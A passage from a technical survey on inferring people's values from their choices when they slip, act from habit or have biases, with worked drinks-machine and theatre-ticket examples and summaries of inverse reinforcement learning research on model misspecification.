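A Bayesian observer has the same problem. As the presses accumulate, the observer rules out every combination of ν and values that doesn't fit the frequencies, but the data can't distinguish between the remaining combinations, so their relative probabilities depend on the prior. Even after a million presses, an observer who ended up thinking every ν from 0 to 0.65 equally likely would still put the probability that coffee is the favourite at about 0.32.

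### Assumptions about the rewards

One way out is to assume more about what the person wants. If the observer is sure that the person wants one drink and is indifferent between the other two, only one solution remains. Coffee and water must be equally common among the deliberate presses, so

0.523 − 0.8ν = 0.103 − 0.1ν,

which gives ν = 0.6 and tea as the favourite. No other pairing works. Making tea and water equal is impossible, and making coffee and tea equal would leave water as the least popular drink instead of the favourite.

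This answer is still useful if the assumption is slightly wrong. If coffee were worth 0.3 to the person, the observer would estimate ν at 0.65 and the value of tea at 1.05, which is close enough for stocking a drinks machine.

Rawat and Rust describe similar assumptions in economics. A common one is an anchor action, whose reward the researcher claims to know in every situation. In one study of people who read stories in instalments, the anchor was to stop reading, with a reward of zero. The model will fit the observed choices perfectly even if the anchor is wrong. Setting the value of water to 0 in the drinks machine example is already such an anchor. It fixes the level of the values but not ν, so a mixture needs at least one more assumption than ordinary reward learning.

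### Raising the stakes

The observer can also estimate ν by changing the situation. Suppose someone offers the person a large sum for every cup of tea. If ν is fixed, the probability of pressing tea rises to a maximum of 0.46. At that maximum, every deliberate press is for tea, so 0.46 = 0.1ν + 1 − ν, which gives ν = 0.6.

Experiments on perception use the same method. *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold* measured the lapse rates of mice using lights about 16 times as bright as those used to find the faintest light the mice could see.

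Many experiments adapt the difficulty to the participant and so include few easy questions. *Psychophysical measurements in children* points out that such procedures don't usually show where the ceiling is, which may help to explain why Prins found the worst biases in them. Researchers can add "catch trials", very easy questions that don't affect the difficulty of the others, but they need many. In *Psychophysics with children*, most participants made no errors in 16 catch trials, but someone who guessed blindly on a third of all trials would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same.

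With so little information from each person, researchers often set an upper limit on the estimated lapse rate in advance. *Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments* describes a limit of 0.1 on the rate of wrong answers, higher than Wichmann and Hill's 0.06, to allow for less attentive elderly participants. An estimate at such a limit reflects the researchers' expectations more than the participant's behaviour.

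The observer can also estimate ν without reaching the ceiling. Suppose a better brand of tea raises tea's value from 1 to 3. The share of coffee presses falls from 0.523 to 0.481 and the share of water presses from 0.103 to 0.061, a drop of 0.042 each. Habitual presses don't respond to the new tea, so all the lost presses were deliberate. Under the softmax rule, each drink loses presses in proportion to how often people chose it deliberately before. Coffee and water must therefore have been equally popular among the deliberate presses. The observer had to assume this earlier, and it again gives ν = 0.6.

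The calculation requires a lot of data. With 1,000 presses before the change and 1,000 after it, the fall in coffee's share has a standard error of 0.022, about half the size of the fall. The calculation also assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which fails when some options resemble each other. If the new tea mainly attracted people who wanted a hot drink, coffee would lose more presses than this assumption implies.

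The change must also affect what people choose deliberately. The observer learns nothing from a new brand of tea, for example, if nobody notices the difference. *Semiparametric estimation of a two-component mixture of linear regressions* (2013) states this condition precisely for a simpler model, in which one part is known and the other depends on a measured quantity. If the slope of that dependence is zero, the data may not determine the weight.

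Estimating ν by raising the stakes also relies on ν staying the same as the stakes change. This is reasonable for a blink but doubtful for a habit. Suppose someone acts from habit 60% of the time when choosing an ordinary drink, but only 10% of the time when money is at stake. The observer will find a ceiling of 0.91 and estimate ν at 0.1, which is correct for the experiment but far too low for ordinary drinks.

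Even in perception, errors on easy questions may not be lapses. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* lists other possible causes, such as low sensitivity or a set of questions with none easy enough. The study counts as lapses only the errors that would remain however strong the signal became. These errors also call for caution, because the title attributes them to exploration. An animal that tries an option to see what happens might do so less often when a wrong answer has worse consequences.

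### Known goals and interrupted habits

Another approach is to give the person a goal. For example, a visitor asks the person for a cup of tea, and the observer counts how often the person brings coffee instead. Because the observer knows the goal, the errors provide information about ν and β rather than about the person's taste. Rawat and Rust give an example from tennis in which researchers assumed that a server wants to win the game, and could then infer the server's beliefs about the chances of winning from the direction of each serve.

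Such a calibration task assumes that people are as prone to habit when running an errand as when getting their own drink. They may well be more careful when a visitor is waiting, in which case the task will underestimate ν.

The observer can instead find a situation in which the habit can't operate. Suppose the person spends a week in another office, where the machine has an unfamiliar touch screen. If habit plays no part there, the person chooses tea 79% of the time and coffee 11% of the time, and the observer sees the deliberate policy directly. Back at the old machine coffee's share is 52%, so

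ν = (0.523 − 0.107) / (0.8 − 0.107) = 0.6.

This assumes that the person wants the same drinks in both places and that the habit was tied to the old buttons. Someone whose habit is to have coffee, rather than to press the top-left button, will look for coffee on the new screen.

A simpler option is to ask. Zhu and colleagues prove that if the observer knows how often a single action comes from the default, this settles the weight:

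ν = r(a) × p(a) / π0(a).

Suppose the observer asks the person after some of their coffee presses whether they had thought about it, and the answer is no 92% of the time. Then ν is 0.92 × 0.65, or about 0.6. Even a rough answer helps, because if at most 95% of coffee presses are habitual, ν can't be more than 0.62. But people may not know why they pressed a button, and asking them repeatedly is likely to make them think before they press.

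### Response times and other people

Response times can help separate habitual presses from deliberate ones without interrupting anyone. Suppose 90% of habitual presses take less than a second, compared with 20% of deliberate ones. Among the slower presses, which are mostly deliberate, the person would choose tea 68% of the time, coffee 22% and water 11%.

The observer doesn't need to know the figures of 90% and 20%. The slower presses are also a mixture of habit and choice, with a smaller ν. For all the presses together, ν is 0.525 if the slower ones contain no habit and 0.65 if they contain as much as the frequencies allow. This narrows the possible range of ν from 0–0.65 to 0.525–0.65, and tea is the favourite throughout.

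This works if response time depends only on whether a press came from habit. But people also tend to take longer over close decisions. A coffee lover who presses coffee at once, and hesitates only on days when tea is tempting, would also produce slow presses that favour tea. The observer would wrongly conclude that coffee was the habit and tea the preference. Ashwood and colleagues found that mice responded at different speeds when engaged and when biased, but this doesn't show that fast responses are made without thought.

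The same arithmetic applies when the observer pools data from different people. For example, if a colleague has the same tastes, the same β and the same coffee habit, but acts on the habit only 20% of the time, the colleague chooses tea 65% of the time and coffee 25%. If the observer assumes that the two people differ only in ν, the first person's ν must lie between 0.5 and 0.65, and tea is again the favourite. If the colleague never acted out of habit, the observer could determine the first person's ν exactly.

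Pooling depends mainly on the assumption that people share tastes. If the first person likes coffee and the colleague likes tea, the observer will mistake a difference in taste for a difference in habit. Pooling therefore suits tasks with an agreed goal, such as winning at chess, better than it suits choosing a drink from a machine.

### Estimating how skilled people are

Beliaev and colleagues pool people in this way to learn a skill from demonstrators of mixed ability. When there is a fixed list of possible actions, their model is

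π(a) = ρ × (best policy)(a) + (1 − ρ) / (number of actions).

This is a mixture with a uniform default and ν = 1 − ρ, where the expertise ρ depends on both the person and the situation. The model lists the skills each situation requires and how good each person is at them, then combines the two lists into a value of ρ between 0 and 1. Someone can therefore be an expert at washing dishes but bad at vacuuming.

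The tie in the drinks machine example also occurs here. Any policy could be an unskilled version of a more decisive one, with everyone's expertise slightly lower to compensate. Beliaev and colleagues prove that their model can rule this out in some cases if the skills each situation requires are already known. If situations share skills, lowering everyone's expertise in one situation also lowers it in others, where the lower value may no longer fit. These adjustments become harder to reconcile as the number of demonstrators grows. In practice, the model has to learn which skills each situation requires, so the proof doesn't fully cover its use.

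In simulations, the method worked well with bad demonstrators. In one test, ten demonstrators steered through a grid with obstacles. One followed a good policy 99% of the time, and the other nine acted almost entirely at random. Ordinary imitation earned an average reward of 0.18, and the new method earned 0.91. The simulated demonstrators made uniformly random errors, as the model assumes, so this shows that the method works when that assumption is right.

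Evidence from people is weaker. Beliaev and colleagues applied the method to chess endgames with only kings and pawns, taken from a database of about ten million online games. They divided the players into five groups by rating but didn't give the model the ratings.

| Group of players | Estimated expertise, ρ | Implied ν |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-rated fifth | 0.921 | 0.079 |
| Second | 0.927 | 0.073 |
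| Third | 0.930 | 0.070 |
| Fourth | 0.933 | 0.067 |
| Highest-rated fifth | 0.933 | 0.067 |

The groups are in the right order, but the differences between them are tiny given that players' ratings ranged from 1,000 to 2,000, and the top two groups are almost identical. The last column doesn't measure the share of moves that players make at random, because weak players make plausible mistakes that a uniform default can't represent. The learned policy, which all five groups share, probably includes many of these mistakes.

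Letting expertise vary by situation didn't improve results in the chess experiment, or in two others with simulated and human data. But it helped in a simulation with three tasks in a row, where each of three demonstrators was good at only one task. When the demonstrators acted almost at random in the other two tasks, the method's average reward was 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator. When all three demonstrators were good at every task, the method did slightly worse than they did.

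For robot arms and other tasks with continuous movements, Beliaev and colleagues replace the mixture with a model in which low expertise spreads movements more widely around the right one. This model has no separate default, so ρ behaves more like β than like 1 − ν.

### Methods that estimate only β

Much of the work on reliability has estimated β alone. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, study people who compare pairs of answers from language models. One dataset of these comparisons has 1,500 participants from 75 countries, some of whom are surely more expert or attentive than others. The model multiplies the difference in reward between two answers by a factor that depends on facts about the participant, such as age. This factor plays the role of β, and it can be negative for someone who tends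 to prefer the worse answer.

The method alternates between improving the estimated rewards and improving the estimated β, since each problem is well behaved when the other quantity is fixed. Liu and colleagues have to assume that they already know part of the formula for β, because otherwise they couldn't distinguish larger rewards from more careful participants.

It matters whether a method estimates β or ν, because the two can explain the same choices on one question but predict different choices on the next. A participant who picks the better of two answers 90% of the time may never lapse but find the choice fairly hard, with βΔQ = 2.2, or may guess blindly 20% of the time and otherwise always pick the better answer. If the difference in quality between the answers doubles, the first participant picks the better one 98.8% of the time, and the second still picks it 90% of the time. A method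 with only β has to fit close and easy comparisons with the same value, and will be wrong about both.

| Method | What it estimates | What the researchers must already know |
|---|---|---|
| Very easy questions | ν | The right answers |
| Beliaev and colleagues, fixed list of actions | ν, by person and situation | That the default is uniform |
| Beliaev and colleagues, continuous movements | A spread, similar to β | The shape of the spread |
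| Fisac and colleagues | β, updated at each step | The person's reward function |
| Liu and colleagues | β, by participant, and the rewards | Part of the formula for β |

The economic models that Rawat and Rust survey don't include habits to estimate either. They are mostly versions of the random utility model, so they treat a habitual press for coffee as a sign that the person wanted coffee that morning.

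Adding a lapse term to these methods would not always be difficult. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) infer one reward function from four kinds of feedback: comparisons, demonstrations, ratings, and stops, where a supervisor interrupts the AI. They use softmax formulas for comparisons and demonstrations, but their method accepts any likelihood that a programmer can write down, so each kind of feedback could have its own ν. This seems sensible, because someone who makes comparisons carelessly may still be attentive when stopping the AI. Estimating each ν would require data that include some cases where the right response was obvious.

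## What a wrong model of behaviour does to the inferred values

Suppose a theatregoer chooses among three kinds of ticket, all at the same price. Standing at the back is worth 0 to her, a seat in the stalls 2, and a seat in a box 3. She follows the softmax rule with β = 2, except that 10% of the time she slips and picks a ticket at random. A booking assistant has years of her bookings and knows that β = 2, but assumes she never slips.

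| Ticket | Value to her | Share under softmax alone | Share with slips | Value the assistant infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0 | 0.002 | 0.035 | 0 |
| Stalls | 2 | 0.119 | 0.140 | 0.69 |
| Box | 3 | 0.879 | 0.824 | 1.58 |

She books the stalls about four times as often as a standing place, so the assistant infers a gap in value of log(4)/2, or 0.69, between them. The same calculation gives 1.58 for the box.

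One evening the theatre offers a lottery ticket with an even chance of a box or a standing place. The lottery is worth 1.5 to her on average, less than the stalls, so she would rather have the stalls. The assistant estimates that the lottery is worth 0.79 to her and the stalls 0.69, so it buys her the lottery ticket.

The slips make standing places 16 times as common in her record and hardly change the other shares. The assistant concludes that she minds standing less than she does. It shrinks the gap between standing and the stalls from 2 to 0.69, but the gap between the stalls and a box only from 1 to 0.89. Even slips on about 5.4% of bookings would be enough to reverse its choice. Assuming a different β wouldn't help, because that multiplies all the inferred values by the same number.

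The inferred ranking of the three tickets is still correct, as it was with random slips at the drinks machine. An assistant that only had to pick the best available ticket would therefore choose well. It goes wrong when it has to weigh the chance of a good outcome against the risk of a bad one.

### Errors that the softmax model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which mismatches an observer can afford. They write f for the behavioural model that the observer assumes and g for the one that describes the person. Each turns a reward function into a policy. Given unlimited data, the observer settles on some reward function R′ for which f(R′) = g(R), where R is what the person really wants. The model f is robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

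- Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the reward functions R₁ and R₂ are equivalent, so the observer's answer is as good as the truth.
- Every policy that g can produce is one that f can produce, so the observer never sees behaviour it considers impossible.
- Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), R₁ and R₂ are equivalent, so the observer would have succeeded if f had been correct.
- f and g are different.

Whether two reward functions count as equivalent depends on how they will be used. Under a weak standard, they are equivalent if they have the same optimal policies. A strict standard requires them to rank all policies in the same order. The reward function inferred by the theatre assistant meets the weak standard but fails the strict one, because it and the true reward function disagree on whether always booking the stalls is better than tossing a coin between a box and a standing place.

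On the strict standard, an observer who assumes softmax can tolerate an error only in β. The person's β may differ from the assumed one, and may even depend on what they want, but they must follow the softmax rule. If they depart from it even slightly, the observer will get the ordering wrong for some reward function.

The weak standard is much easier to meet. The observer finds the right optimal policies if and only if the person gives every action a nonzero probability and gives the highest probability to exactly the best actions. Uniform slips meet this condition, but the coffee habit at the drinks machine doesn't, because it makes coffee the button the person presses most often.

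People who plan around their own mistakes can also break this condition, because the "best action" in the theorem is the one that would be best if the person made no mistakes later. The walker who allowed for a wrong turn at the fork took the main road slightly more often, although the short cut was better for anyone who turned correctly. An observer who assumes the usual softmax model will therefore infer that the walker likes the main road more.

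Assuming that people behave optimally is even riskier. Skalse and Abate prove that this model tolerates no misspecification, even on the weak standard. Softmax with an entropy bonus at each step resembles ordinary softmax on the strict standard, tolerating only a wrong weight on the bonus.

These results are about guarantees, which a single awkward reward function can break. They also treat a tiny error in the ordering of policies the same as a disastrous one.

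### How large the errors can get

To distinguish small errors from large ones, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced "equivalent" in the conditions above with "at most ε apart". This requires a suitable measure of distance between reward functions. Straight-line distance is unsuitable because doubling every reward moves a reward function a long way without changing which actions are best. Two reward functions with tiny values can also be very close together even when they make opposite actions optimal.

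They use a distance called STARC. It first removes from each reward function any differences that cannot affect the ranking of policies, then scales what remains to length 1, and takes half the straight-line distance between the results. The distance runs from 0, for reward functions that rank all policies identically, to 1. For a single choice, the first step subtracts the average value. The theatre assistant's answer is 0.13 from the truth, and the answer of an observer who ignored the coffee habit is 0.58 from it.

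Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. One example involves the discount factor, γ. "Shaping" a reward function means giving every place a number Φ and adding γΦ(new place) − Φ(old place) to the reward for each move. Along any route these additions cancel, apart from a constant set by the starting point, so they change nobody's choices. We therefore can't tell from behaviour how much shaping a reward function contains.

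The shaping is harmless if everyone uses the same γ. But if the observer infers the rewards with a γ of 0.90 and then plans with 0.89, each move leaves 0.01 × Φ(new place) uncancelled. Φ can be arbitrarily large, so this remainder can outweigh the real rewards. In their longer treatment, Skalse and Abate prove that with any such mismatch, whatever the observer sees will fit pairs of reward functions as far apart as the distance measure allows, unless actions make no difference to what happens next.

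An actual learning program probably wouldn't return a reward function with enormous shaping when a simple one fits as well. Skalse and Abate give an extreme example in which the observer knows that only one particular move earns any reward, so a wrong discount factor does no harm.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, although they also start with a bad case. They consider choices from a continuous range, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, they construct a hypothetical person whose most likely actions are the observed ones, and whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes in every situation and under every reward function. Yet the squared error in the inferred rewards is more than half its largest possible value.

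In Hong and colleagues' example, the action is a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ sets whether low or high actions earn more reward. The person follows the softmax rule unless θ is below 0.001, in which case they are a billion times more drawn to a narrow range of actions around the one the observer happens to see. If the range is narrow enough, the person's overall behaviour hardly changes. But if the observed action is close to 1, the observer will infer a high θ when the true θ is nearly 0. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, because the example places the quirk exactly at the action the observer sees.

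Their positive result requires policies to be strongly log-concave. Roughly, as the reward parameters change, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards by at least some amount c. The expected squared error in the inferred parameters is then at most

(2/c) × KL divergence between the person's real policy and the assumed one,

averaged over the situations the person visits. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the error, so improving the model should pay off steadily.

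The limit can be very loose. In the theatre, the divergence is 0.07, but the squared errors in the two seats' values add up to 3.7, over fifty times as much. When one option is much better than another, softmax gives it nearly all the probability, so the curve is almost flat and c is tiny.

Slips can also break the log-concavity condition, which the theorem requires of both the person's policy and the assumed model. With two options and 10% slips, the mixture violates the condition for any action that softmax alone would choose less than about 19% of the time. With unlimited data, however, the proof requires only the assumed model to be log-concave, so the guarantee holds for an observer who wrongly assumes softmax but not for one who correctly assumes the mixture, whose likelihood may have several peaks.

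Hong and colleagues also show that the effect of a wrong discount factor is at most proportional to the size of the error, whereas Skalse and Abate find that any error can be ruinous. The results can differ because Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one reward function, which rules out unlimited shaping, and treat ambiguity as a separate problem. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases and that Hong and colleagues measure error by straight-line distance.

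Hong and colleagues simulated people moving through three small grids, each with a nearby prize worth 1 and a more distant goal of unknown value. On 30% of moves, the person went in a direction they hadn't chosen. Some simulated people underestimated this randomness, and others cared too little about the future. In both cases, the error in the inferred value of the goal grew at most in proportion to the divergence. The same held in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, where the observer had to infer the position of the landing pad.

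Ten people also played Lunar Lander, and they often misjudged gravity and crashed before reaching the pad. A network trained to imitate their games stood in for the human. The observer modelled the human as following this network with probability α and a nearly optimal policy otherwise. This is the mixture formula with ν = α and the imitated behaviour as the default. As α rose, the inferred position of the pad became more accurate.

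This suggests that accounting even partly for people's habits helps. But at α = 1 the observer's model is identical to the network that stands in for the human, so the error was bound to be small there. The observer also had to infer only a single number for the unknown reward, which leaves far less room for error than inferring most of what people care about.

### Overestimating how carefully people choose

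A wrong β is guaranteed to be harmless, even on the strict standard, when data are unlimited and rewards can be any size. Researchers still estimate β because, with few observations and a fixed reward scale, it determines how quickly the observer becomes confident about the person's values.

Suppose someone at the drinks machine wants tea and always weighs the options, with β = 2, but one day presses coffee by mistake. The observer starts with equal probabilities for the three drinks. If the observer also assumes β = 2, it then assigns a probability of 0.107 to the person wanting tea. That probability is 0.007 if the observer assumes β = 5, and 0.212 if it assumes β = 1.

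Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied this with simulated people who moved around grids of coloured squares. The observer had to infer the value of each colour by choosing among 1,000 possible reward functions. It learned from demonstrations, from comparisons between two routes, or from when the person stopped a robot.

The observer first estimated β from a calibration phase, in which the person pursued four known reward functions and gave five pieces of feedback on each. It then received five pieces of feedback about the unknown reward. When people made many errors, this observer did much better than one that assumed β = 1, and about as well as one that knew the true β. Setting β too high was more harmful than setting it too low, so Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the low side.

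Three short proofs support this. If someone's choice is worse than the best one by some gap, its probability under the true reward is at most exp(−β × gap). For a gap of 1, this limit is 0.37 at β = 1 and 0.00005 at β = 10, so an observer who assumes too high a β all but rules out the true reward. A higher β also concentrates the observer's belief on fewer reward functions.

The remaining proof is less convincing because it leaves out the denominator of the softmax formula, which also depends on the reward. The proof is meant to show that if the person never errs, the true reward is a best-fitting explanation whatever β the observer assumes. But if tea is worth 1 and coffee 0.5, and someone always presses tea, a reward function that makes coffee worth 0 fits the presses better than the true one. The main support for the advice to guess low is therefore the simulations and the other two arguments.

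Ghosal and colleagues then gave their simulated people systematic biases. Some neglected the future, some cared mostly about the most intense moment of an experience, and some overestimated the chance of good outcomes. All of them followed the softmax rule with β = 1 on their distorted values, so an observer that assumed β = 1 had the correct amount of noise and was wrong only about the bias.

Fitting β still helped with neglect of the future and the focus on intense moments, but it made no difference with optimism. For all three biases, an observer with the correct model of the bias often did much better. For neglect of the future, the fitted β was about the same whichever reward the person pursued, so the value fitted in the calibration phase also suited other rewards. For optimism, the fitted β varied more between rewards. At the most extreme levels of optimism, no reward function combined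 with softmax came close to producing the observed behaviour.

The theatre example similarly shows that a lower β can reduce the distortion caused by slips but can't remove it. If the assistant had watched the theatregoer choose among tickets whose values it knew, it would have fitted a β of about 1.34 instead of 2. It would then value the stalls at 1.03 and a box at 2.35. Both values are nearer the truth, but the assistant would still prefer the lottery, at 1.17, to the stalls.

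Which questions to ask also depends on β. In the simulations, careful people revealed most through demonstrations, while careless people revealed more by comparing two routes. In a demonstration, people can choose any available action, and careless people often choose ones that reveal little about what they want. A well-designed comparison limits them to two informative options.

Ghosal and colleagues tested their method on seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. They made the controls for demonstrations slippery. Fitting β improved what the observer learned from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was largest when the observer could choose what to ask. The sample was very small. The researchers also told participants what to value, so the study doesn't show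 how well the method finds values people already have.

### Mistakes that reveal more than good choices

Unlike the errors so far, some errors can make people's values easier to see. Suppose a machine has only tea and coffee. One person values tea at 1 and coffee at 0, and another values tea at 1 and coffee at 0.9. If both choose perfectly, both always press tea, and an observer can't tell them apart. If both follow the softmax rule with β = 2, the first presses tea about 7.4 times as often as coffee, and the second only about 1.2 times as often.

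Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, turn this into a theorem. In some choices between two options, perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while softmax behaviour reveals it completely. (This takes enough observations to know the person's policy exactly.)

They also tested eight kinds of irrationality in simulation, including softmax noise, optimism, an exaggerated sense of control and several forms of short-sightedness. They changed the equation that a planner uses to value situations, one part at a time, and ran the simulated people in 20 random environments, each with 10 situations, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. When the observer knew the correct model, seven of the eight kinds were, at some strength, more informative than perfect rationality. The exception was a model of how people perceive gains and losses.

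A driving simulation illustrates the reason. The driver had to merge between two other cars and had one of four preferences, which differed in how much the driver valued speed. The observer knew how far ahead the driver planned.

| Steps the driver planned ahead | Typical probability the observer gave the true preference |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 0.25 |

Guessing at random among four preferences would also give 0.25. The far-sighted driver merged in much the same way whatever the preference, so the observer learned almost nothing about it. The short-sighted driver who cared a lot about speed tried to overtake by going off the road, which revealed the preference.

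Errors help in this way only if they depend on what the person wants. Random slips and fixed habits don't, and they hide some of the informative errors.

The benefit also disappears when the observer has the wrong model. Chan and colleagues had the observer assume softmax with β = 10 when the person had one of the other biases. This could be worse than not learning, because the observer became confident in the wrong answer. In one small grid, a short-sighted person went for a nearby prize because they couldn't see far enough ahead to notice a larger one. The observer concluded that the nearby prize was worth nearly as much.

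A partly correct model was often good enough. Observers who knew the kind of bias but not its strength usually beat those who assumed softmax, as did observers who modelled short-sightedness as heavy discounting when the person planned only a few steps ahead. The comparison slightly disadvantages softmax because the observer never fitted β to the person, and Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting it recovers some of the loss.

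All these people were simulated, because researchers need to know the true reward function to score an inference, and they can't look it up for a real person.

### Donuts and kale

Short-sightedness can also come from a conflict within the person. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) models a dieter choosing between a donut and a kale smoothie. The automatic system 1 values the options by taste, with the donut at 1 and the smoothie at 0. The deliberate system 2 values them by their effect on the diet, with the donut at −1 and the smoothie at 1.

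System 1 suggests an action a*, its own favourite. System 2 can overrule it, but this takes effort. The effort of choosing action a instead is

ψ × (r₁(a*) − r₁(a)),

where r₁ is system 1's reward and ψ is how hard self-control is for this person. The dieter chooses the action with the highest value of

r₂(a) − ψ × (r₁(a*) − r₁(a)),

where r₂ is system 2's reward. The donut scores −1, as it requires no self-control, and the kale scores 1 − ψ. The dieter therefore picks the kale only if ψ is at most 2.

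If the dieter orders today and eats tomorrow, each system discounts the outcome. Let γ₁ and γ₂ be the discount factors of systems 1 and 2, with γ₁ smaller because system 1 is less patient. The dieter orders kale if ψ is at most 2γ₂/γ₁, which is 3.3 when γ₁ = 0.6 and γ₂ = 0.99. Someone with a ψ of 3 would eat a donut today but order kale for tomorrow.

If the dieter applies the softmax rule to the scores above, the result is the multiplying rule, with a default policy proportional to exp(βψr₁). System 1 suggests actions, and system 2 can make them less likely. This differs from the mixture formula, in which a habit either takes over or doesn't. Unlike the coffee habit, this default policy has its own goals and can involve planning.

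Peysakhovich placed the dieter on a grid with one donut and one kale smoothie, and set ψ to 5. The dieter can't resist a donut that is within reach or one step away. From two steps away, the dieter would choose kale, because the limit on ψ rises to 2 × (0.99/0.6)², or about 5.4. So a dieter who starts in the corner walks to the kale by a route that avoids the donut.

The size of the dieter's detour depends on what system 1 expects. A "naive" system 1 assumes that it will get its way at every later step, so it resists each step that leads away from the donut. This makes being near the donut tiring, so the dieter stays well away from it. A "sophisticated" system 1 knows when system 2 will overrule it later and doesn't resist in advance, so the dieter passes just one step away from the donut. Peysakhovich finds the naive version more plausible but leaves the question to experiments.

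He then simulated many walks from every starting square and ran an ordinary inverse reward learning program on them. He gave the program the true discount factors, but it modelled the dieter as having a single set of values and making softmax choices. It inferred that the dieter likes donuts, because dieters who start near the donut eat it, and someone with one stable set of values would do that only if they wanted it.

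When the program used the correct two-system model, it inferred that only system 1 likes donuts. When it wrongly assumed a sophisticated system 1 for dieters with a naive one, it still ranked their preferences correctly. When it made the reverse mistake, it again inferred that the dieter wants donuts.

An assistant that believed this would offer the dieter a donut. Suppose the dieter has only the kale, which is worth 1 to them and requires no self-control. If ψ = 5, they will eat the donut and their score will fall to −1. If ψ = 1, they will refuse it, but the effort of resisting will still lower their score from 1 to 0. Peysakhovich argues that such interventions can make people worse off but doesn't simulate them.

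The argument assumes that system 2's values are the person's true values, as Peysakhovich acknowledges. But someone miserable on a diet they adopted to please others may be better off eating the donut. An observer who always sided with deliberation would also bring coffee to the person who had given it up.

### People who are still finding out what they like

A dieter knows how donuts taste, but a new subscriber to a film service may not yet know which genres they like. They may try westerns, musicals and thrillers before discovering that they only enjoy thrillers. An observer who assumed stable tastes would count the early westerns as evidence that the subscriber likes westerns.

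*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer in such cases when it sees the person's choices but not how much the person enjoyed them. It considers two kinds of learner. A "no-regret" learner's average shortfall from the best fixed policy shrinks towards zero over time. A softmax learner always chooses by the softmax rule with the same β, but applies it to estimated values that gradually approach the true ones.

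The observer updates its estimate after every choice. It succeeds if its average error per choice approaches zero as the number of choices grows.

| What the observer wants | No-regret learner | Softmax learner |
|---|---|---|
| To act well on the person's behalf | Possible | Conjectured |
| To predict the softmax policy that fits the true values | Impossible | Conjectured |
| To know the value of every option | Impossible | Possible |

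The results are the same whether the person faces one repeated choice or a series of changing situations.

An observer can easily act well on behalf of a no-regret learner by copying what the person did last time in the same situation. If the person's choices are improving, so are the copies, and the observer's total loss exceeds the person's by only a fixed amount.

We cannot learn the rest of a no-regret learner's preferences, because a successful learner may stop trying anything else. A subscriber who watches only thrillers might hate musicals or like them just as much, and the viewing record would be the same either way. Chan and colleagues found the same difficulty with perfect choosers.

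A softmax learner keeps making informative errors. The observer counts how often the person has chosen each option and takes

R(a) = (1/β) × (log share of a − average log share) + constant.

The early choices distort the shares, but their influence fades. The observer must know β, and the guarantee applies only after the person has tried every option. The guarantee is also weak if some option is chosen very rarely, because the error bound is inversely proportional to the smallest share.

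The conjectured entries look less open than the table suggests, at least for a single repeated choice. If an observer's estimated values are all within some margin of the truth, acting on them loses at most twice that margin, so the guarantee for values already implies one for acting well. The conjectures would add a limit on this loss that doesn't get worse when some options are rare.

People who make slips or have lasting habits fit neither description. The tea drinker gets tea on only 37.5% of visits, and that share never rises. The theatregoer isn't a softmax learner either, and her booking assistant went wrong by using the formula above.

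### How accurate the model has to be

The pessimistic and optimistic results are compatible because they concern different things. Skalse and Abate show that an observer can guarantee very little if the guarantee must hold for every possible reward function. Hong and colleagues, Chan and colleagues, and Ghosal and colleagues mostly measure average errors in small simulations. Their observers knew in advance that the reward was one of a limited set or depended on a single number, which rules out many of the cases behind the pessimistic results.

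The optimistic results are the better guide for a narrow task, such as finding out where someone is trying to land. They are less useful for learning what a person values in general, where nobody can list the possible reward functions beforehand. The evidence from people is also limited to seven participants in one study and ten in another, and in both studies the task set the goal.

The theatre example shows why a roughly right model can be enough for one purpose and not for another. Suppose the assistant now allows for slips but is wrong about how common they are:

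| Assumed slip rate | Inferred value of the stalls | Inferred value of a box | Assistant buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69 | 1.58 | Lottery ticket |
| 5% | 0.95 | 1.88 | Stalls, narrowly |
| 9% | 1.52 | 2.51 | Stalls |
| 10% (true) | 2.00 | 3.00 | Stalls |
| 10.5% | 2.94 | 3.95 | Stalls |

An assumed slip rate of half the true one is just high enough to get the decision right, which fits Chan and colleagues' finding that knowing the kind of bias is often enough. The inferred gap between the stalls and a box stays close to 1 throughout, but the inferred value of the stalls over standing ranges from 0.69 to 2.94. Overestimating the slip rate by half a percentage point raises that value by 0.94, while underestimating it by a full point lowers it by 0.48.

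The assistant learns how bad standing is almost entirely from the few times she books it, and nearly all of those bookings are slips. The same is true of any outcome people take care to avoid. Their behaviour clearly shows that the outcome is bad, but the estimate of how bad it is depends heavily on the assumed error rate.

The assistant could find its mistake by offering her the choice it is unsure about. If she had to pick between the stalls and the lottery, she would take the stalls about 71% of the time, even with her slips, while the assistant that ignores slips would expect 45%. About thirty such choices would probably be enough to show that its model was wrong, though not whether the error was in how it treats slips, in β or in its idea of what she likes.

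## Whether behaviour alone can separate defaults from values

So far, the observer at the drinks machine has known the person's habit, but a real observer would usually have to infer it too. Suppose the observer knows only how often the person presses each button in the long run: 0.523 for coffee, 0.375 for tea and 0.103 for water.

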